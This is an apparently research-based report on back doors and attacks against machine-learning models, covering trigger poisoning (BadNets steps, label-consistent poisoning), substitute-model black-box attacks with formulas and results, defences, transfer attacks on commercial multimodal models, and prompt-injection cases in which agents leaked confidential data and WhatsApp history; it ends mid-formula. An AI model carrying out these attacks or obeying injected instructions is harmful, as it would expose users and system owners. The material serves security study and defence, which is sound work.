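# Back Doors in Machine-Learning Systems and the Case for Testing for Them

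## What is a back door in a machine-learning system?

A back door in a machine-learning system is hidden behaviour that somebody has planted in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The trigger may be a word, a phrase, a patch in the corner of an image, a topic or some other condition. The model works as its owner expects unless the trigger is present, in which case it switches to the behaviour the attacker wanted, called the target behaviour. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a face-recognition system that controls entry to a building and lets in an intruder who wears a certain piece of jewellery. Many authors write "backdoor" as one word, and some say "Trojan".

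The term comes from ordinary computing, where a back door is a covert way around a login or an encryption scheme. For example, a programmer might write a fixed user name and password into a login program, so that anyone who knows them can get in. An attempt to plant a back door in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, was discovered in November 2003. The two-line change looked like a check on whether a program had administrator rights, but it used one equals sign where the programming language needs two for a comparison, so the code granted the rights instead of testing for them.

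A person who reads that code carefully can find the fault and correct it. Machine-learning models have no equivalent lines of code to check. As Hendrycks and colleagues point out, their behaviour comes from numbers learned by an optimisation procedure, and a short patch to the code cannot fix their errors.

### Training, weights and deployment

Those numbers are the model's weights, or parameters. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of machine-learning security, treats a model as a function h that takes an input x and a list of parameters θ and returns a prediction. Suppose a company wants a program that recognises traffic signs for a car. Its engineers collect photographs and label each one with the sign it shows. A learning algorithm runs the photographs through the function, compares each prediction with the label, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The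 engineers then measure accuracy on a test set of photographs they kept out of training.

Language models work on the same principle, with text instead of photographs. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes such a model as a long list of matrices of numbers. Developers often train a finished model further on a narrower task. This is called fine-tuning, and it changes some or all of those numbers.

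Deployment means using the model on inputs it was not trained on. The weights normally stop changing at this point, and the model runs alongside other software. In the car, a camera takes a picture, a program converts it to numbers, the model returns a probability for each kind of sign, and a controller decides whether to brake. Some systems keep learning from the data they receive in use, which is called online learning, so their weights can still be influenced long after launch.

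### Two senses of the phrase

The term "back door" is sometimes used loosely for any opening through which an outsider can influence a model, whether or not anyone made the opening on purpose. A warning about back doors uses the term this way if it relies on the 2016 experiment in which Papernot and others made remotely hosted models misclassify images by querying them. Nobody had planted anything in those models. Researchers who study back doors usually use the term more narrowly, for a planted behaviour with a trigger. In this report, "access point" means the opening and "back door" means the planted behaviour.

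A back door differs from the access point used to plant it, and the two need different remedies. An attacker needs an access point to plant a back door, but can use the same one to ruin a model's accuracy or extract private training data. Closing the access point afterwards does not remove a back door already in the weights. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also lists these attacks separately, with one entry for back-door poisoning and another for "evasion", in which the attacker changes the model's input but not the model.

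### The access points, from data collection to use

The 2016 survey covers the whole path that data takes through a system, which the traffic-sign reader can illustrate. The path starts with data collection, where an attacker may add new photographs to the training set, which Papernot and colleagues call injection, or change the photographs and labels already there, which they call modification. Both are forms of data poisoning. Even an attacker who can only read the data can use it to train a substitute model and practice attacks on that model.

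During training, an attacker can tamper with the learning algorithm itself. Papernot and colleagues call this logic corruption, and in the 2018 version of their survey they place it at the strong end of their scale of attackers. They add that it can be easy if a company hands training to a dishonest contractor. After training, the weights are stored in a file, and anyone who can write to that file can alter the model without touching the training data.

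When the system is in use, an attacker can put a sticker on the road sign, interfere with the camera or the conversion software, corrupt the model, or change its output before it reaches the brake controller. How much an attacker can do at this stage depends on what they know about the model. An attacker with white-box access can read the model's weights and internal activity, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. In online learning, the inputs are also training data. The survey describes an attack on a detector of unusual network traffic that periodically retrained itself on recent data. The attacker fed it a few well-chosen data points at a time, which gradually moved the boundary between normal and malicious traffic.

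Systems built on language models have more parts than a sign reader, and therefore more access points. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, lists the places where an attacker can introduce dormant behaviour into an AI agent, a language model connected to tools such as e-mail or a file system:

| Access point | How an attacker gets in | How long the effect lasts |
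|---|---|---|
| Weights, or an adapter (a small set of add-on weights) | Poisoned data, fine-tuning, direct editing, a substituted copy | Travels with the file and may survive further training |
| Stored memory and reference documents | A poisoned record or summary | As long as the store keeps the record |
| Supporting code: start-up instructions, plug-ins, tool descriptions | A malicious extension or an altered setting | Across restarts, depending on the design |
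| Files that accompany the weights, such as chat templates | An altered template | Travels with the model, although no weight has changed |
| The input of the moment | An e-mail, web page or tool result | Until the session ends, unless something copies it into memory |
| Executable files | An unsafe loader, installer or script | As long as ordinary malware would |

Matsuoka reserves the term "model-weight backdoor" for the top row. A poisoned memory or plug-in can produce the same dormant, conditional behaviour while the weights stay clean, and an investigator who sees only the damage may be unable to tell which was the cause. The repairs differ, however, since a fresh copy of the model does not remove a poisoned memory. The culprit does not have to be the original developer. Matsuoka's list of possible culprits includes people who fine-tune, compress, package or distribute a model.

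### A formal definition

Matsuoka defines a back door as a conditional policy, a policy being a rule that gives the probability of each possible output or action. In simplified notation, let x be everything the system takes into account, a an output, and T a test that returns 1 if the trigger is present in x and 0 if it is not. The probability that the system produces a is then

p(a | x) = p₁(a | x) if T(x) = 1, and p₀(a | x) if T(x) = 0,

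where p₁ is the malicious distribution of outputs and p₀ the benign one. In the full version, x splits into the user's input, the state of the environment, the stored memory and the configuration of the supporting software, and T may depend on all of them. The trigger can therefore be a date, the name of a connected tool, or something that builds up over several turns of a conversation.

This definition barely restricts what T can be, which is a large part of why back doors are hard to find. *BehaviorGuard* (2026), a paper on agents that learn by trial and reward, gives two examples of triggers, a patch of three by three pixels in the corner of the screen and a particular sequence of actions over four consecutive time steps. Its definition also compares the back-doored policy with the policy of a clean model, which a buyer seldom has. The two policies must approximately match on inputs without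 the trigger, and on inputs with it the back-doored policy must approximately match the attacker's target.

Khilar's worked example shows both branches in a small language model. The model learns to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even if the user suggests a wrong city. Khilar poisons a fraction of the training examples by putting the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front of the question and changing the answer to agree with the user. When a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the finished model answers Lima, but it agrees on Quito if "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question.

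### How an adversarial example differs

Like a back door, an adversarial example makes a model go wrong when an attacker chooses, but it works on a model nobody has tampered with. It is an input that somebody has altered, usually slightly, to cause the error. Papernot and colleagues describe finding one as an optimisation problem: given a picture x that the model classifies correctly, find the smallest change r such that x + r is still a valid picture but receives a label the attacker has picked. A faster method, which needs the model's weights, changes every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases the model's error. A model that read handwritten digits with close to the best accuracy of its day misclassified 89.4% of the images altered in this way.

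Adversarial examples exploit weaknesses that are a by-product of training. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish them from back doors by timing: attackers create adversarial examples when the model is already in use, and insert back doors while it is being made. Someone who plants a back door can therefore choose a convenient trigger beforehand and use it on input after input. An attacker who relies on adversarial examples has to work with whatever flaws the model has, and usually has to compute a new alteration for each picture.

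A model's behaviour alone does not always show whether it has a back door. For example, a patch that misleads the model on many different pictures might be a planted trigger or an accident of training, and telling which may require knowing the model's history.

### Three measures

The attacker wants the target behaviour to appear reliably with the trigger, the model to work normally without it, and accidental activations to be rare. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) defines a measure for each aim, using a language model that switches from English to German when a trigger appears. A perfect back door scores 1 on all three. Attack success rate is the share of outputs with the trigger in which the model switches to German. Clean accuracy is the share of outputs without the trigger in which it does not switch. Near-trigger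 accuracy is how often the model correctly ignores a phrase that is similar but not identical to the trigger.

In an invented example, an e-mail filter sorts messages into junk and genuine, and somebody has planted a back door that lets junk through if it contains the words "blue heron". A tester who knows the trigger collects 100 junk messages and 100 genuine ones, none with the phrase. The filter classifies 95 of the junk messages and 97 of the genuine ones correctly, so its clean accuracy is 192 out of 200, or 96%. When the tester adds "blue heron" to the 100 junk messages, 98 of them pass as genuine, so the attack success rate is 98%. When the tester adds "grey heron" instead, the filter still stops 93 of them, so its near-trigger accuracy is 93%.

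Five junk messages got past the filter with no phrase in them, so the back door accounts for the rise from 5 to 98. "Grey heron" let through only two more than the baseline of five. Definitions of clean accuracy vary a little. The 96% is the share of correct answers, which is how Khilar defines it. Souly and colleagues count only whether the target behaviour is absent, and by their definition the filter's clean accuracy would be 95%, the share of junk without the trigger that it stopped.

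In experiments, adding a back door sometimes makes a model worse on ordinary inputs. Khilar's models kept their clean accuracy of about 0.88 after the poisoning, with an attack success rate near 1. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, made one person's natural voice the trigger for a false transcript. In Whisper-medium, a speech-recognition model, the attack worked on 90.2% of that person's recordings and misfired on 1.7% of other people's. But on one set of ordinary speech not used in training, the model's word error rate roughly doubled, from 6.7% to 13.2%, which an attentive owner might notice. Clean accuracy is also the only one of the three measures that an owner can check without knowing the trigger.

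### Early history

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues asked what an attacker could do to a program that learns to tell network intrusions from normal traffic. They separated causative attacks, which change what the program learns through its training data, from exploratory attacks, which only probe it. They warned that a gradual causative attack on an online learner might be hard to notice, and suggested testing the trained program on a special set of known intrusions to see whether it missed too many. Two years later, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless. This attack poisoned the training data without creating a back door, and every user of the filter would have seen the damage.

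Krčo and colleagues credit the first hidden Trojan in a neural network to Geigel (2013), who trained a network on a compromised dataset so that its weights held a malicious payload as well as what it needed for its normal task. A specific input caused the system to interpret the stored data as the payload. Geigel's design required modified program code as well as compromised data, whereas the BadNets experiments of 2017 required only altered training examples.

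## How can an outsider manipulate a deployed model just by querying it?

An outsider can manipulate a deployed model with only black-box access, meaning the ability to send it inputs and see its outputs. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues used such access to attack image classifiers hosted by three companies, and the classifiers mislabeled most of the altered pictures they received. The attack produces these altered pictures, called adversarial examples, but plants no trigger, so it supports the concern about back doors only in a loose sense of the term.

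The fast method of making adversarial examples, which shifts every pixel by a small amount ε, needs the model's weights. Earlier attackers without the weights needed their own large labelled dataset. Papernot and colleagues assumed that the attacker has neither. They trained a second model, the substitute, to imitate the target and used the substitute's weights in place of the target's.

### The substitute-model attack

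The attacker may send the target any picture x and sees only the label that comes back, written Õ(x). Asking about every possible picture is hopeless, since a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 pixels, and with K shades per pixel there are K⁷⁸⁴ images. The researchers also tried random noise, but substitutes trained on noise failed to learn, probably because noise looks nothing like the pictures the target normally handles. The method that worked starts from a few realistic pictures and grows the set:

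1. The attacker collects a small starting set, for example ten pictures of each handwritten digit.
2. The attacker chooses a type of model for the substitute F. It only has to suit the task.
3. The attacker sends the pictures to the target and records the labels.
4. The attacker trains F on the pictures and labels.
5. The attacker makes one new picture from each picture in the set, adds the new ones to the set, and goes back to step 3.

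The rule for making a new picture is

x_new = x + λ · sgn(J_F(x)[Õ(x)]).

J_F is the Jacobian of the substitute, a table of how much each output changes when each pixel changes slightly. The square brackets select the row for the label that the target gave to x. The function sgn keeps only the sign of each entry, and λ is the step size, which was 0.1 in the main experiments on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the target labeled a picture as a 7, and one of its pixels has brightness 0.4. If brightening that pixel raises the substitute's score for 7, the new picture has 0.5 there, and if brightening lowers the score, it has 0.3. The step changes the picture in directions in which the substitute's output varies, so the target's labels for the new pictures help show where the target's class boundaries lie.

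Each round keeps the old pictures and adds one new picture for each of them, so a starting set of 100 doubles to 200 after one round and reaches 6,400 after six. Labeling each picture takes one query to the target, so six rounds take 6,400 queries in total and ten would take 102,400.

When the substitute is ready, the attacker applies the fast method to it:

x* = x + ε · sgn(∇ₓ c(F, x, y)),

where y is the correct label, c is the substitute's error, and ∇ₓ c is the gradient, the list of how much the error changes with each pixel. This formula resembles the earlier one but has a different job. The step of size λ produces training data for the substitute, while the step of size ε produces the picture that the attacker finally sends to the target.

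### Results against MetaMind, Amazon and Google

The company MetaMind trained neural networks for customers online. The researchers uploaded 50,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and 36 hours later the service returned a classifier with 94.97% accuracy. They could not choose or inspect its design. They then trained a substitute model, starting from 150 other MNIST images, and used it to alter 10,000 test images with a perturbation size of ε = 0.3. MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the altered images.

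The starting images came from the same collection as the target's training data, which might have made the attack easier. The researchers therefore repeated it with 100 digits they had drawn themselves on a laptop trackpad. MetaMind's model still misclassified 78.72% of the altered images, even though the second substitute classified digits with only 67% accuracy. In another test, on traffic signs, the least accurate of three substitutes worked as well as the others or better, because a substitute only has to err in the same directions as the target.

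The attacks on Amazon and Google needed fewer queries. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, reported them in detail. With 800 queries to each service, the product of three doublings, they trained substitutes by logistic regression, a much simpler technique than a neural network. Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of the resulting examples and Google's 88.94%. The full results, again with ε = 0.3, were:

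| Queries | Type of substitute | Amazon's model misclassified | Google's model misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | Neural network | 87.44% | 84.50% |
| 800 | Logistic regression | 96.19% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with sampling | Neural network | 95.68% | 91.57% |
| 2,000, with sampling | Logistic regression | 95.83% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | Neural network | 96.78% | 97.17% |
| 6,400 | Logistic regression | 96.43% | 92.05% |

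With "sampling", the attacker stops doubling the set of pictures after three rounds and instead adds one new variant of each of 400 randomly chosen pictures per round, so six rounds require 800 + 3 × 400 = 2,000 queries. In these runs the researchers also reversed the sign of λ from time to time, which made the substitutes imitate the target better.

The researchers had set up all three target models through their own accounts, so they harmed nobody, and they told the companies what they had found. The percentages count any wrong label as a success, and Amazon's and Google's models already misread about 8% of ordinary digits. An ε of 0.3 also shifts each pixel by up to 30% of the range from black to white, which is a large change, though the digit stays readable. Amazon disclosed in its documentation that its service used logistic regression, which has little resistance to adversarial examples.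 The experiments showed that keeping a model's design secret did not protect it, but they left open how a large, modern system would have fared.

### Why examples transfer between models

The attack depends on transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. *Transferability in Machine Learning* measured it for five types of handwritten-digit classifier. More than 94% of examples transferred between two logistic regressions trained on different data, and at least 49% transferred between two neural networks. Neural networks misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27% of the examples made on other types of classifier, and decision trees misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29%. Combining all five types in a committee that decided by majority vote did not prevent transfer, since the committee still misclassified up to 44.14% of the examples.

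Gradients partly explain why examples transfer from one model to another. The fast method uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, so it adds the same alteration for two models whose signs match. Papernot and colleagues compared the signs in their substitutes with those in a target whose weights they could read, using a chi-squared test, which measures how far two sets of data depart from independence. The scores ran from 61,403 to 88,813, against 596 for a pair of random patterns. The agreement was strongest in the middle of the image, where the digit is, and grew as the substitute trained. The researchers offered this as an intuition and left a formal treatment to later work. *Learning Securely*, a news article on the attacks in Communications of the ACM, reported that researchers did not fully understand why examples transfer.

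*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives a fuller account. It defines a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, so that it tends to point to the right class. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each picture. Some features are useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards a model for using any feature that predicts the label, including patterns too faint for people to notice. Models trained separately on similar data are likely to learn the same non-robust features, and a change that reverses those features will then mislead all of those models.

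Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. They altered each training picture slightly until a standard model put it in a wrong category, then changed the label to match the error. To a person, the new labels all look wrong. Yet a new model trained only on these pictures classified 63.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly when the wrong labels were chosen at random, and 43.7% when every picture in a category got the same wrong label. Guessing would give about 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%. The alterations must therefore have carried real information about the categories.

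Ilyas and colleagues then trained five different network designs on the mislabelled pictures. The designs that learned most from the pictures were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original model, as the theory predicts. But the theory does not cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples that do not transfer to other models and found that a model cannot learn the categories from them.

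Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) objected in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that these brittle features are shortcuts tied to supervised learning, where each picture comes with a label. The features worked well there but were of little use to models trained in other ways, such as by reconstructing hidden parts of a picture. If the paper is right, shared features explain transfer between similarly trained models better than transfer between very different ones.

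### Defences that hide the gradient

Most attacks follow the gradient, so many early defences tried to remove or hide it, a strategy known as gradient masking. One of them, defensive distillation, trains a second network on the probabilities that a first network produces, which flattens the gradient around the training pictures. Papernot and colleagues found that distillation stopped direct attacks on the protected model with the fast method, but examples made using a substitute model succeeded at every setting they tried. The substitute had not been distilled, so its gradient was intact, and the protected model still made the same kinds of error.

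They had more success with adversarial training, in which a model trains on adversarial examples with the correct labels. The defense worked better when the training examples had larger alterations. A digit classifier trained against alterations of 0.15 misclassified 38.54% of the substitute's examples when the attacker used 0.3. One trained against 0.3 misclassified only 1.31% of them, and 10.30% when the attacker used 0.4. Google's service did not let customers add such examples at each step of training, so the researchers added a large batch to the training data and had the service train a new model. That model misclassified 94.2% of a new substitute's examples after three rounds and 100% after six.

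Gradient masking also fails against an attacker who can read the weights. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference that year, all of which had been designed by people who claimed they resisted white-box attacks. Seven of the defences relied on unusable gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and the seventh partly, while keeping to the limits that each defence's designers had set on the attacker.

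The attackers chose their method according to how each defence hid the gradient. Some defences cleaned the picture with a step that has no gradient. Cleaning changes a picture only slightly, so the attackers ran that step as usual but computed the gradient as if it did nothing. Other defences altered the picture at random, so the attackers averaged the gradient over many random alterations. A few ran the picture through a long optimisation loop that made the gradient vanish or explode, so the attackers rewrote the problem in variables that avoided the loop.

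Athalye and colleagues also listed signs of masked gradients. These include a black-box attack doing better than a white-box attack, random guessing finding errors that a gradient search misses, and an attack failing even when it may change the picture without limit. Adversarial training showed none of these signs, but it gave only partial protection. The best version kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.031. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show that no attack works, because an attacker needs only one that does. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot also raise this difficulty in their argument about testing.

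### Altered images against current models

People now send pictures mostly to multimodal language models, which take images as well as text. Like the digit classifiers of 2016, these models are vulnerable to transferred images. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, tested five recent commercial models in August 2026. For each pair of unrelated pictures, they altered the first until five openly available vision models, used as substitutes, represented it much like the second. They then asked each commercial model to describe the altered picture in no more than 25 words. The attack counted as a success if GPT-4o, another language model, scored that description at least 0.5 for similarity to the commercial model's own description of the second picture.

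| Model tested in August 2026 | Attack success rate on 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% |

This task is harder than the one in 2016 because the attacker must produce one particular wrong answer and can change each pixel by at most 16/255 of the brightness range, about a fifth of the earlier allowance. A score of 0.5 is a fairly loose standard, and the judge is a model. But an older attack, tested on six slightly earlier commercial models under the same rules, succeeded only about 0.1% of the time, so accidental matches are rare. The test does not show what would happen if a model had to act on the picture instead of describing it.

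Other groups have had similar results. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, averaged a 77.1% success rate on ten leading models with only three substitutes. Their method also got unsafe images past content moderation. Setting a model to reason for longer did not reliably stop the attack and sometimes made it more effective. Newer versions can be more vulnerable. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. The attacks also work through the web pages that ordinary customers use. In one example from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude models all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog.

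Nie and colleagues offer a partial explanation for why such different systems share the weakness. They compared how the later layers of separately built vision models arrange the same 1,000 pictures, and found strong similarities between their substitute models and the models under attack. They could do this only for open models, because companies do not publish the inner workings of commercial ones.

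Cleaning the picture before the model receives it helps somewhat. When Jia and colleagues tested 100 pairs on six commercial models, the attacks succeeded 85.5% of the time on average without cleaning. Saving the picture as a compressed JPEG lowered the rate to 80.3%, and smoothing it with a median filter lowered it to 60.5%. The most effective of the six methods tested, a neural network trained to remove such alterations, lowered it to 58.7%. None of these attacks was designed to withstand cleaning, so an attacker who accounted for it might do better.

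Adversarial text has become harder to transfer between models than adversarial images. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) describes prompts that attackers develop on open language models to get past the refusals of closed ones. The best version of the attack succeeded in 46.67% of attempts on GPT-4.1 but 18.67% on the newer GPT-5, where every rival method with reported results scored zero.

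### What query limits achieve

A company can make it harder to attack a model by learning from its answers if it caps each customer's queries or looks for suspicious patterns in them. If a service allowed each customer 100 queries a day, the 800-query attack would take one customer eight days, but eight accounts working together could finish it in one. Papernot and colleagues warned that an attacker who spreads queries over several users would be hard to detect. They expected larger inputs and more complex models to require more queries, but they did not test their attack against a working limit.

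Query limits do more against attacks that need more queries. Papernot and colleagues cite an attempt by Tramèr and others to recover the exact values of a small neural network's 2,225 weights, which took 108,200 queries. They also cite a trial-and-error attack on malware detectors that took six days to find 500 variants that escaped detection. Its inventors concluded that it made too many queries to be used against a remote service.

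The image attacks of 2026 mostly avoid query limits. Nie and colleagues made their images entirely on openly available models and did not query the target until the image was finished. A cap on queries offers little protection against this, because the first query the company receives may already be the attack. The attacker loses some reliability by not testing on the target, but this may not matter much. As Papernot told Communications of the ACM, "for an adversary, sometimes just a small success rate is enough."

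### Prompt injection

An outsider can also manipulate a language model through its input without a substitute model or any mathematics. In this attack, called prompt injection since 2022, the model follows instructions in text that it should only process. Suppose a developer builds a translation service by putting "Translate this into French" in front of whatever the customer types. If the customer types an instruction to ignore that request and write something else, the model may follow it.

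An attacker can manipulate a model that someone else is using. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) defines an indirect prompt injection as one that hides instructions in content an AI agent retrieves, such as a document, web page, support ticket or tool output. Someone who has never had an account with the service can therefore influence the agent by publishing a page it will read. Query limits don't prevent this, because the victim's own agent makes the query.

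Prompt injection resembles an older attack on databases called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a command. Programmers can prevent that by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model receives both as one stream of text and has no dependable way to tell them apart. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may therefore never be fully preventable the way SQL injection is, and advised organisations to focus on limiting the damage.

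Two cases from 2025 show what that damage could be. In June the security firm Aim Labs disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let a specially written e-mail make the assistant give away confidential information without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in May and knew of no affected customers. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes an earlier demonstration in which another firm, Invariant Labs, offered an AI agent a harmless-looking tool that supplied a random fact each day. The tool later changed its own description to include instructions about the user's WhatsApp account, and the agent forwarded the message history to a stranger. The user never had to approve the malicious tool, because its instructions made the agent misuse a WhatsApp tool that the user had already approved. The attack did not change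 the model's weights, though its delay makes it look like a back door.

Prompt injection remained an open problem in 2026. In July, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents, including Anthropic's browser assistant, Claude for Chrome, within ten days, and attributed all four attacks to the same flaw. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that by August criminals were developing their own tools for indirect injection. SmarterArticles reports that the security company Check Point detected about five times as many indirect injections in May as in March, close to 1% of all prompts it observed. Some of that rise may reflect better detection.

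Training models on more examples of known attacks does not guarantee more protection. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported in November that training on more injection attacks had left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of successful attacks may consist mostly of one attack with small variations, so its size is a poor measure of how many different attacks a model can withstand.

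## How is a hidden trigger planted, and how little access is enough?

An attacker usually plants a trigger by adding training examples that pair the trigger with the target behaviour. The model learns this link the same way it learns its normal task. In the 2017 experiments that made the method known, the attacker ran the whole training process. By 2025, researchers could put a back door into a 13-billion-parameter language model by adding 250 documents to its training text. An outsider could probably get that many documents into a training set through ordinary websites.

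### Stamping and relabelling

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2019), in *BadNets*, a study they first circulated in 2017, considered a customer who pays an outside company to train a network. The customer specifies the network's design, gets the weights back, and accepts them if the network is accurate enough on a validation set, a collection of pictures that the trainer has never seen. A dishonest trainer cannot attach a separate trigger detector, because that would change the design. The trainer has to find weights that make the agreed design do both jobs, and Gu and colleagues found such weights by poisoning the training data:

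1. Choose a trigger and the label it should produce.
2. Copy a randomly chosen fraction of the training pictures.
3. Stamp the trigger onto each copy.
4. Change the label of each copy to the one the attacker wants.
5. Add the copies to the original pictures and train the network on all of them.

Suppose the training set contains a handwritten 7 labelled as 7, and the same 7 with a bright dot in the corner labelled as 8. The network can match both labels only if its answer depends on the dot. It could memorise one such pair as an exception, but with thousands of dotted digits in many people's handwriting, the simplest rule that fits them all is one based on the dot.

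Gu and colleagues tried this on the MNIST digits with a small network that was 99.5% accurate when trained on clean data. One trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, and another was a small pattern of bright pixels there. They had checked that this corner was always dark in ordinary digits, so the trigger could not appear by accident. Using the single pixel, they trained a separate network for each of the 90 ways of mislabeling one digit as another. In the worst case, 0.09% of the digits with the trigger were not given the attacker's label. The error on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and in some networks fell slightly.

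In a harder version, the trigger made the network add one to the digit shown, so the network still had to recognise the digit correctly before giving the wrong answer. This worked on more than 99% of stamped digits. The error rate on ordinary digits was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the network without the back door.

These attackers had a lot of control. In some runs Gu and colleagues had to adjust the settings of the training algorithm before it would learn both tasks, which someone who only supplies data cannot do. They also used a lot of poisoned data. The attack still worked when stamped images made up 10% of the training set, which they presented as a small share. Adding more stamped images made the trigger more reliable but raised the error on ordinary digits.

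### A sticker on a stop sign

For a more realistic test, Gu and colleagues used 8,612 photographs of American traffic signs and a network that found each sign and classified it as a stop, speed-limit or warning sign. The triggers were pictures about the size of a Post-it note, pasted digitally onto the sign. Stop signs with the trigger got the label "speed limit".

| Trigger | Average accuracy on ordinary signs | Stop signs with the trigger read as speed limits |
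|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The averages hide a drop in accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs. The network with the bomb trigger recognised 76.3% of them, compared with 88.3% for the clean network. A customer might notice this gap, but only by comparing the network with a clean one, which someone who needs to buy a network would not have.

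The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This was only one sign, but it suggests that a trigger added digitally to the training pictures can also work as a physical object.

In another version, the sticker could make the network mistake any sign for a randomly chosen wrong one. The network classified only 1.3% of the stickered signs correctly. The network without the back door classified 82.0% of the same pictures correctly, so the sticker itself made the signs only a little harder to read.

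### Why normal accuracy survives

A back door can leave clean accuracy almost unchanged because the two things the network has to learn hardly conflict. Training on the poisoned data looks for weights θ that make this total as small as possible:

Σ L(F(x; θ), y) + Σ L(F(T(x); θ), t).

The first sum covers the ordinary pictures x with their correct labels y, and the second covers the stamped pictures T(x) with the attacker's label t. F is the network, and L measures its error on one picture.

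A very simple model might compute its score for the label "8" as s(x) + w · d, where s(x) depends on the shape of the digit, d is the brightness of the corner pixel and w is a weight. In ordinary digits d is zero, so w · d is zero however large w is. Training can therefore raise w until a bright corner pixel alone decides the answer, without changing the score of any ordinary digit.

Real networks are more complicated, but Gu and colleagues found something similar inside theirs. The digit networks had developed filters in their first layer that seemed only to detect the trigger. The traffic-sign networks had no such filters, perhaps because the signs appeared at many sizes and angles, but three groups of neurons near the end of their image-processing layers became active only when the sticker was present.

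The customer's check fails because a validation set contains only ordinary pictures, which don't activate the trigger neurons, so the check measures only the first sum.

### What survived retraining on Swedish signs

Gu and colleagues also tested whether a back door survives when a developer downloads a network and fine-tunes it for another task. They took a back-doored network for American signs and retrained it, using only clean pictures, to sort Swedish signs into five categories. As is common, they kept the layers that extract shapes from a picture and trained the three final layers from scratch.

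The new network was 74.9% accurate on ordinary Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of a network derived from a clean American one. When the sticker was present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, while the other network's fell only to 70.2%. The neurons that detected the sticker still responded to it because they were in layers that the retraining did not change. The final layers were retrained on signs without stickers and had not learned to ignore the signal.

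The surviving effect was much weaker than the original. Gu and colleagues measured it as lost accuracy, not as a switch to a label the attacker chose. They strengthened the effect by editing the American network's weights directly before passing it on. Multiplying the weights leading into the trigger neurons by 20 reduced accuracy on stickered Swedish signs to 45.1%, but it also reduced accuracy on ordinary ones to 68.3%.

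### Poisoning with correct labels

A stop sign labelled as a speed limit looks wrong to anyone who checks the data. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, showed that such pictures are easy to find. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted pictures and ran it over a training set of 50,000, of which 100 were poisoned. When they inspected the 300 pictures whose labels were least likely according to the classifier, they found about 20 that were poisoned and clearly mislabelled.

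An attacker can keep every label correct by stamping the trigger only on pictures that already belong to the target category, such as pictures of birds if the target is "bird". Turner and colleagues found that this hardly works. Even at a poisoning rate of 25%, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one category. A network can recognise a stamped bird from its wings and beak without learning anything about the stamp.

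Their solution was to make the birds harder to recognise. Standard training algorithms adjust the weights most in response to examples that the model gets wrong, so a confusing bird with a clear stamp pushes the model towards using the stamp. They produced the confusing pictures in two ways. One used a generative network G, which turns a list of numbers into a picture. They found the numbers z₁ that reproduce a bird and the numbers z₂ that reproduce something else, such as a horse, and then generated

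x = G(τ · z₁ + (1 − τ) · z₂),

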